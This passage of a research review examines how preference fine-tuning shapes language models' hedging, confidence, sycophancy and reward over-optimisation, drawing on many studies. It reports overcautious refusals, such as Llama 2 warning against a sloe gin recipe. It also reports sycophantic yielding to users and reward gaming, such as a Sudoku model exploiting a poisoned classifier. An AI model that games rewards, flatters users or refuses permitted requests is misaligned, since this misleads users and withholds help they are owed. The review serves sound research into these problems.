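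The pattern is much weaker in the preference data behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of losing responses and 4.47% of winning ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in losing responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators therefore had a mild tendency to reject hedged answers but did not favor expressions of certainty. That tendency may be partly justified, since hedged answers are often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine deployed models to indicate their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. If a model stopped hedging, users would lose that information, and in a further experiment people relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, nearly 90% of the time.

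Annotators can unintentionally favour confidence because they miss errors in confident text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a smaller sample.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
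|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the researchers' order. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The cautious answers may really have contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Across all responses, rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show a bias.

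Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by keeping the answer fixed. They made two copies of each response taken from RewardBench and attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response had been rejected in the original data.

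Leng and colleagues also conclude that PPO makes models' stated confidence less accurate, but their results support this less well. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. For Llama3-8B, the error was lower after PPO in nine of twelve tests. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98% after SFT and nearly 100% after PPO. PPO could therefore add little confidence and mostly made the answers more accurate. For Mistral-7B, the error barely changed.

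They did find that a different reward reduces overconfidence. One of their two methods removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the answer, and then computes

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer alone, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores a point below. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this cut the calibration error of Llama3-8B's direct answers from 0.17 under standard PPO to 0.05, with about the same accuracy. The method treats a high reward as a sign of correctness, so it can only work as well as the reward model does.

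The bias has persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a recent benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. All five scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias considerably by removing a single direction from the reward model's last hidden layer, as they did for length bias. Hedging is therefore easy to read from a trained reward model, but this doesn't show that the model learned it early.

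Models can also be too reluctant to leave a question unanswered. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 frontier models rarely declined to answer even when the prompt set a penalty for errors. Those models had been through several kinds of training, so preference fine-tuning is only one possible cause.

### Judges, prompts and harmlessness

A judge who can't check the facts will notice an admission of doubt but may miss a confident mistake. Such a judge will also find little to object to in a broad statement that is nearly always true. Vague but confident answers benefit from both tendencies, so the two sets of findings are compatible. This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies varied vagueness and stated uncertainty together.

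A judge who checks every claim encourages hedging instead, because "possibly a dog" is harder to mark wrong than "a dog". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to caption images by comparing individual claims, penalizes excessive hedging. It multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each "perhaps" or "appears" beyond an allowance that depends on the caption's length. The penalty shows that the developers considered such hedging a serious risk, but not how often a model used it to gain reward.

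The effect of a refusal on ratings also depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues found that on summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other kind of error. If the request is for help with a crime, the judge may prefer a refusal.

Anthropic's early assistants illustrate the second case. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two aims conflicted. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The paper traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies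 to harmful requests. Its new method took harmlessness judgements from an AI model that followed written principles, and aimed for an assistant that would explain its objections instead of evading the question.

Refusals can also spread to requests that only resemble harmful ones, much as answer tags spread from one mathematics problem to another. In an example from Hosking and colleagues, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was asked for a sloe gin recipe. It warned that making the drink might be illegal and the ingredients toxic, and advised against trying. The researchers' system prompt, which told the model to avoid harmful or illegal content, may also have contributed. When they also told it to be authoritative, it suggested consulting a medical professional before drinking alcohol, then enthusiastically began the recipe.

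The same model sounded more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways. The result does show that a model can sound assertive and still add frequent disclaimers.

### When hedging changes during training

Most comparisons over time are between training stages. Zhou and colleagues found that the base and supervised versions of GPT-3 produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the reverse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 22,267 questions after each stage of its training. The model made 258 confident errors after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Because the counts were taken only at the end of each stage, they don't show whether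 confident errors increased before or after other changes within a stage.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) follows a single run in which a reward model scored the responses. The entropy of the policy's outputs fell steadily from the SFT model onwards, meaning its probabilities became more concentrated. The policy didn't necessarily sound more confident, since a model can assign a probability of 99% to the words "I'm not sure".

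*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) comes closest to recording how evasion develops within a training run. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored correctness. The share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90% to 11%. But average length also rose, from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of the run, close to the 256-token limit. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or the limit may have cut off its answers before the final line. Because the reward came from a formula, the run also can't show what a model would learn from human or AI preferences.

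A limited search found no study that measures both accuracy and any of the four kinds of hedging at successive checkpoints of a single preference fine-tuning run. The claims that models learn early to hedge and that they learn early to sound confident are therefore untested.

A test would need to include the model from before preference fine-tuning, because habits of wording can come from earlier stages of training, as *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found for "wait" and similar words in reasoning models. It would also need large samples. If 5% of responses contain a hedge, as in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, a fall to 4% would eliminate a fifth of the hedged responses but be indistinguishable from noise with 500 responses per checkpoint.

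## Agreement with the user across training stages

Sycophancy means agreeing with, yielding to or flattering a user when the evidence does not warrant it. Researchers have now measured it at many stages of training. In several open models, much of it is present before preference fine-tuning begins, though the usual explanation is that preference fine-tuning teaches models to agree because judges reward agreement.

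### The case against preference fine-tuning

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four kinds of sycophancy:

| Kind | What the user does | Sycophantic response |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Says they like or dislike an argument, a poem or a solution | Warmer or colder comments on the same text |
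| Answer | Suggests a wrong answer to a factual question | Lower accuracy than without the suggestion |
| Mimicry | Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | An analysis that repeats the mistake |
| Backing down | Objects to a correct answer without giving a reason | An apology or a new, wrong answer |

They found sycophancy in all five assistants. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

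To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dialogues. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a logistic regression used the results to predict which response the annotator had chosen. It predicted 71% of held-out pairs correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features equal, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of being chosen. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. The estimate for matching beliefs combines separate labels for stated and implied beliefs, which may raise its rank.

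The reward model used to train Claude 2 sometimes showed a stronger preference for agreement. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive agreeing response above a correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven because the agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 samples and the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreeing responses, although the agreeing responses still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Some of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore probably a preference for detail.

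Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy through two reinforcement-learning runs, one for Claude 2 and one for a 52-billion-parameter model with a different reward model. Feedback sycophancy increased in both. Mimicry sycophancy also increased in Claude 2's run, while in the other run answer sycophancy increased and mimicry showed no clear trend. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses with Claude 2's reward model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, which the researchers took as a sign that pretraining and SFT had contributed.

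Perez and colleagues, whose 2022 work was also the source of the 52-billion-parameter model in the second run, had reached a similar conclusion about opinions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2022 work, large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. RLHF may therefore change how a model comments on a user's poem without changing how often it agrees with the user's political views.

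### When optimisation raises agreement

The covariance rule for features in general predicts that weak optimisation will raise agreement if agreeing responses score higher, on average, than corrections. Shapira and colleagues also derive the exact change for any strength of optimisation. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and a fraction $p$ of the starting policy's responses endorse it. For the ideal policy at strength $s = 1/\beta$, their result is equivalent to

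$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $p_s$ is the new fraction, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{s\,r}$ over the agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over the corrections.

The exponential gives the highest-scoring responses more influence as $s$ increases, so agreement can fall under weak optimisation but rise under strong optimisation. Suppose that 30% of responses agree at the start and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and the other 10% are unusually persuasive and score 4, for an average of 0.4. At $s = 0.25$, the share of agreeing responses falls to 28%. At $s = 1$, it rises to 50%, because the persuasive responses get much more weight under the ideal policy. If a longer run resembles stronger optimisation, the increase in agreement in this case would come late in training.

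A reward model can learn from its annotators to favour agreement, but a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing responses and corrections has the same sign as the annotators' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response in each pair. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. The average log-odds are still slightly negative, so corrections receive the higher average reward.

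Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions with questions from Sharma and colleagues' evaluation. They collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement averaged a higher score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several responses from another model, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its SFT version over the full set of prompts. These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they don't show when agreement changes during training.

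The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example, a penalty of 0.85 points at $s = 1$ would return agreement to 30%. The resulting policy would have the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more than the starting policy does. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. Using it would require a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also would not reduce any sycophancy the starting policy already had.

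In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation among reports that attribute such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training. The case suggests that a change in the reward can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but it provides little evidence about where the model's existing sycophancy came from.

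### Open models at each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints from successive training stages of three open models on three tests. The rebuttal test measures how often correct answers to mathematical and medical questions become wrong after the user argues against them. The opinion test measures how often the model takes the side the user has already taken. The social test measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's assumptions in personal advice. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

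| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
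| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, it rose by about 0.3 points on average. The effect depended on the model. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests, and SmolLM3 on none.

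The 92% figure understates some of the changes. A model that chose sides at random would score about 50% on the opinion test, so part of every score isn't sycophancy. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's SFT score was 83% of its score after DPO. Of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained between its base and DPO checkpoints, SFT added 12.7 and DPO added 7.2. On the social test, SFT produced nearly all of the rise in every model. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference tuning, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

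To find out which training data might be responsible for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Adding this direction to the activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic in open-ended replies, but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. On average, SFT and preference data activated it about equally in SmolLM3, while preference data activated it more strongly in OLMo 3 and less strongly in Tülu 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference tuning, and the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly in each model were all SFT datasets.

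This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring datasets contained many personas and cheerful words such as "glad", so the direction may partly measure tone. Counting examples also doesn't distinguish imitating a response from learning to prefer it to another. In all three models, the preferred responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones, which suggests that the preference data did favour agreement.

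### The amount and the pattern of yielding

A model's average rate of yielding to the user can stay the same through preference tuning while the questions on which it yields change. Suppose a model yields on 40 of 100 questions before tuning and on 40 afterwards. If the two sets were unrelated, only about 16 questions would be in both, and the tuned model would yield on about 24 questions where it previously did not.

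Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how models respond to a user's opinions and challenges. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, each running from a base model to a released one. In one of their 240 moral questions, a narrator has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers insert an answer as though the model had given it. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer or makes a neutral remark, and the model answers again. Huang and Cai define capitulation as the increase in the probability that the model abandons the inserted answer after an opinion or challenge, compared with after a neutral remark.

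In most lineages, capitulation was present before post-training, but it arose at different points. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. The K2-Horizon models capitulated from their first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B did so relatively little until SFT, which raised capitulation from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the base and released models, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

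The pattern of yielding mostly formed later. Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly pressure would affect a released model on each question. They first used only an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added that checkpoint's own response to pressure. Their measure is the share of the remaining prediction error that the added information removes:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the response to pressure}}{\text{squared error without it}}$$

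A value of 0 means the earlier checkpoint's pattern does not improve prediction, and 1 means it allows perfect prediction. The median for base models was 0.03. For the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 models, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.89 for SFT checkpoints and from 0.78 to 0.97 for DPO checkpoints. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the prediction error, while predicting from a model trained differently from the same base removed 19%.

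On the peanut question, Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model responded very differently to an opposing opinion, although both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base. The opinion raised Hermes-3's probability of abandoning the inserted answer from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised the Instruct model's only from 0.49 to 0.60.

These results don't establish that DPO creates most of the pattern. The DPO checkpoint is often the last one before the release, so if the final stage changes the model little, the two will be alike regardless of what happened earlier. Part of the pattern, and sometimes most of it, was already in place after SFT. In OLMo-2 32B, however, most of the pattern formed during the final reinforcement learning, and five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base kept much more of the base's pattern, with values from 0.33 to 0.94.

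Huang and Cai's results change how to interpret the small average effects that Yang and colleagues found. Preference tuning could change which users get bad advice while leaving a model's sycophancy score almost the same.

### Deferring to a claim and abandoning an answer

Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to study 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. They separated the influence of a suggestion from the firmness of the model's own answer. The lead is the log-probability of the model's answer minus that of the suggested option, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is 2.1, so a push of 1.5 doesn't change the answer. If the probabilities are 50% and 25%, the lead is only 0.7, and the same push changes the answer.

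Post-training increased the lead by a factor of about 2 to 20. A tuned model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even though a suggestion shifts it just as much. A low rate of changed answers can result from this larger lead rather than from sensible evaluation of the user's claim, and the larger lead makes the model more likely to keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

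All four base models (Tülu 3 shares its base with Llama-3.1) shifted towards an option when someone in the prompt claimed it was correct. They also ranked speakers much as the tuned models did, with a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. The base and released models put the two speakers in the same order in 196 of 200 cases (ten such comparisons, on four datasets, for five pairs of models).

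Much of this effect in the base models came from the mere mention of an answer, not from deference to anyone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. An opinion from the user or a professor added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention in base models. It added between two and four units in the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, while the Llama-3.1 models hardly changed. Pretraining therefore produces weak deference, which some post-training recipes make much stronger.

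The tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged developed differently. Yao and colleagues tested it by having the user reply to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models in which they could measure this abandoned at most 20% of their answers at nearly every level of certainty. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned more than its base model did. The released models abandoned over half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

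This behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint abandoned the most answers and DPO reduced the rate, just as Tülu 3's rebuttal score fell in Yang and colleagues' test. In OLMo-2, the rate grew at every stage, much as OLMo 3's rebuttal score rose after SFT. Together, the two studies suggest that preference tuning's effect on this behaviour depends on the recipe.

### Why the studies differ

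Some of the disagreement is about how often base models abandon an answer when challenged. Yao and colleagues found that they seldom do so after an objection with no content. Yang and colleagues found that they give up correct answers 59–78% of the time when challenged with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations. Such rebuttals could reasonably sway a model without firm knowledge. Huang and Cai also found that most base models capitulate, but they inserted the answer being challenged, and a model may easily drop an answer it would never have given.

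Even similar tests have produced conflicting results. According to Yao and colleagues, a rerun of one of the 2022 opinion tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models. They also cite work by Blank and colleagues in which models' tendency to abandon answers when challenged grew mainly during preference optimisation. Base models often respond incoherently to questions in a chat format, so their results depend heavily on the prompt and on which responses the researchers discard.

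Which training stage appears responsible for the increase in agreement also depends on where the comparison starts. Someone who compares Tülu 3's opinion scores before and after DPO will attribute the whole 7.2-point increase to preference tuning, but someone who starts from the base model will attribute most of the increase to SFT. Sharma and colleagues began their curves at the start of reinforcement learning, so the curves don't show how much of the earlier sycophancy came from pretraining and how much from SFT.

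The training methods and model sizes also differ. The laboratory runs used reinforcement learning against reward models trained partly on human judgements, and the policy generated new responses throughout training. The open models in Yang and colleagues' study used DPO or a related method, and they are much smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the policy less opportunity to find persuasive responses that agree with the user and that a reward model overvalues. The results from the open models therefore don't rule out that RLHF has a larger effect in commercial systems.

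These results also don't rule out human preferences as a source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already been through preference tuning. A new model could copy sycophancy from their responses during SFT, and comparing stages would then make SFT look like the source even if preferences had originally caused it. As a preliminary check, they measured a dataset of human preferences from Stanford and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. That makes a purely human source less likely but doesn't exclude it.

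### Informing and pleasing during preference tuning

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what happens within a training stage, which comparisons between stages can't show. The researchers used checkpoints spaced evenly through preference tuning. They gave models stories such as one in which a speaker tastes a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and must choose among eight descriptions. A speaker who wants to be kind about a one-star cake may call it "not amazing".

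The researchers fitted the choices to a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes that a speaker chooses a description $u$ with a probability that increases with

$$U(u) = \omega_{\mathrm{inf}}\,U_{\mathrm{inf}} + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}\,U_{\mathrm{soc}} + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}}\,U_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The three terms represent giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance those two goals in a particular way. The weights $\omega$ show how much each term matters. A fourth parameter describes the balance the speaker wants to display.

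Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. All four parameters changed most in the first quarter of training, which shows that preference tuning can quickly change the trade-off between informing and pleasing users. Because the weight on information also changed in that period, the result doesn't show that models learn to please users before they learn to inform them.

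The direction also varied. Models trained on UltraFeedback, whose AI judges assess truthfulness among other qualities, gave more weight to information than models trained on the HH data. The HH-trained models gave more weight to making the listener feel good, most clearly under DPO. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm.

The starting models were already instruction-tuned, and the researchers then trained them for one epoch of SFT on the preferred responses, so the models could have learned part of the trade-off before the first measurement. Being tactful about a cake also differs from being sycophantic about facts, and the study didn't track accuracy on factual questions.

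### What "learned early" can mean

When a model agrees with users before preference tuning begins, the claim that it learned this early has at least two meanings. The claim can refer to training as a whole, and the evidence supports that for many open models, though the point at which they learn it ranges from early pretraining to SFT. It can also mean that the model discovered agreement early in preference tuning, as a shortcut to reward. That can't be true of agreement the model had already learned by imitating text or example responses.

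If the claim refers to preference tuning alone, agreement has to rise during that stage, before accuracy or another measure of substance improves. Most of the studies include no measurements taken during the stage. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, but they didn't compare the timing with gains in substance. Agreement did not increase in several open models, and preference tuning made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer.

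An existing tendency to agree with users may make rapid change more likely, since features that already vary across the starting policy's responses tend to change first. If a policy endorses a false belief in 40% of its responses, even a small difference in reward can quickly raise that rate if the reward model favours agreement, or lower it if the reward model favours correction. This early change wouldn't require a bias in the network towards agreement.

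Researchers could test this directly by asking the same factual questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, at closely spaced checkpoints from the SFT model onwards. Accuracy without the opinion would measure substance, and the drop in accuracy when the opinion is added would measure sycophancy. They would also need to record how strongly the model prefers each answer over the alternatives, because a model that becomes more certain will change fewer answers even if it gives the user's opinion the same weight. Results should be reported for individual questions too, since a model could stop deferring to users on arithmetic and start deferring on medical questions while its average stayed the same.

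## Over-optimisation, where measured quality rises first and falls later

Studies of over-optimisation find that answer quality rises early in training and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Some of the later decline comes from surface features such as excessive length. If models learned surface heuristics first and substance later, longer training should improve their answers. These findings seem to show the reverse order, with improvements in substance coming before the surface changes.

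### A gold reward model in place of human judges

Tracing this rise and fall with human judgements would be expensive, because quality has to be measured at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

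They compared PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, with best-of-n sampling, which has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\beta$ means the gains wear off sooner. Larger proxy models had smaller $\beta$, so policies could optimise against them for longer before quality fell.

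The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$ gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance under reinforcement learning.

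Take a reinforcement-learning run with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$:

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so its square root $d$ is roughly proportional to training time. If this run ended at $d = 12.2$, the policy would make 81% of its peak quality gain in the first 16% of updates and reach the peak after about 37%.

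The curve is less certain at its beginning, which is the part of training that matters most for what a model learns first. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that it probably doesn't hold there.

### Why quality rises and then falls

By the covariance rule, optimisation raises the average gold score at first if the gold and proxy scores are positively correlated across the starting policy's responses. A proxy that had learned only "longer is better" would meet this condition if the gold model tended to give longer responses higher scores. An early rise in the gold score therefore doesn't show that the responses improved in substance.

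Random error in the proxy can't explain the later fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra proxy point brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

gold points. With equal variances, that is half a point. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

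Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, using length as their example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

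The gold score is also an imperfect measure of substance. One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave "A sponge" 0.48 and a full sentence about potholes, which the proxy model also scored highest, 0.55. One example isn't enough to establish a bias towards longer answers, but it shows that the gold model can score a wrong answer above a correct one. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the gold labels are a further source of over-optimisation, which their experiment can't detect.

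### Over-optimisation in DPO and related methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality follows a similar path. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

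Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most runs with a weak constraint did best after about 25% of the first epoch, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The researchers used only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peaks may have been somewhat earlier or later. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so under IPO.

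The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but the best-of-n form, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall are better established than the exact shape of the curve.

DPO can go wrong partly because its loss does not control the probability of responses outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that produces A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always produces C and is equally likely to produce A or B the rest of the time.

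Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in implicit reward was explained by length on the policies' own responses. Length explained more in small models and at small KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or limited room to move from its reference model, relies more on simple features. If small budgets resemble early training, length may matter most while measured quality is rising. But implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so this measurement has the same weakness as Park and colleagues' similar one.

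DPO over-optimises other features besides length. In this experiment, Park and colleagues' length correction changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not prevent the win rate from falling and may have made the fall worse. In their own run on dialogues, however, the corrected policy improved through both epochs.

### Surface features that grow during a run

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, directly measured the growth of a surface feature. They trained a classifier on experts' error markings to score each token of a translation, then used the scores as rewards to train a Chinese-to-English translation system. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors. The classifier gave ellipses almost full reward throughout training, and the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than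 three-quarters.

Quality did not rise first in this case. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and did not exceed 21.0 in any later run. In other runs, the system overused "conduct" or "in accordance with". The overused phrase therefore varied from run to run, with no sign of a fixed order.

The same researchers showed that a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its reward without first improving in quality. They trained a model to complete Sudoku grids, using a reward classifier that was 99.3% accurate on test data. However, 0.05% of the classifier's training examples were invalid grids labelled as valid, and all of these ended in 7. Soon after reinforcement learning began, most of the model's grids ended in 7. Fewer than 15% were valid at any point, compared with 74.7% for a model trained only to imitate valid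 grids. The researchers had chosen the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which makes exploitation more likely than in ordinary training.

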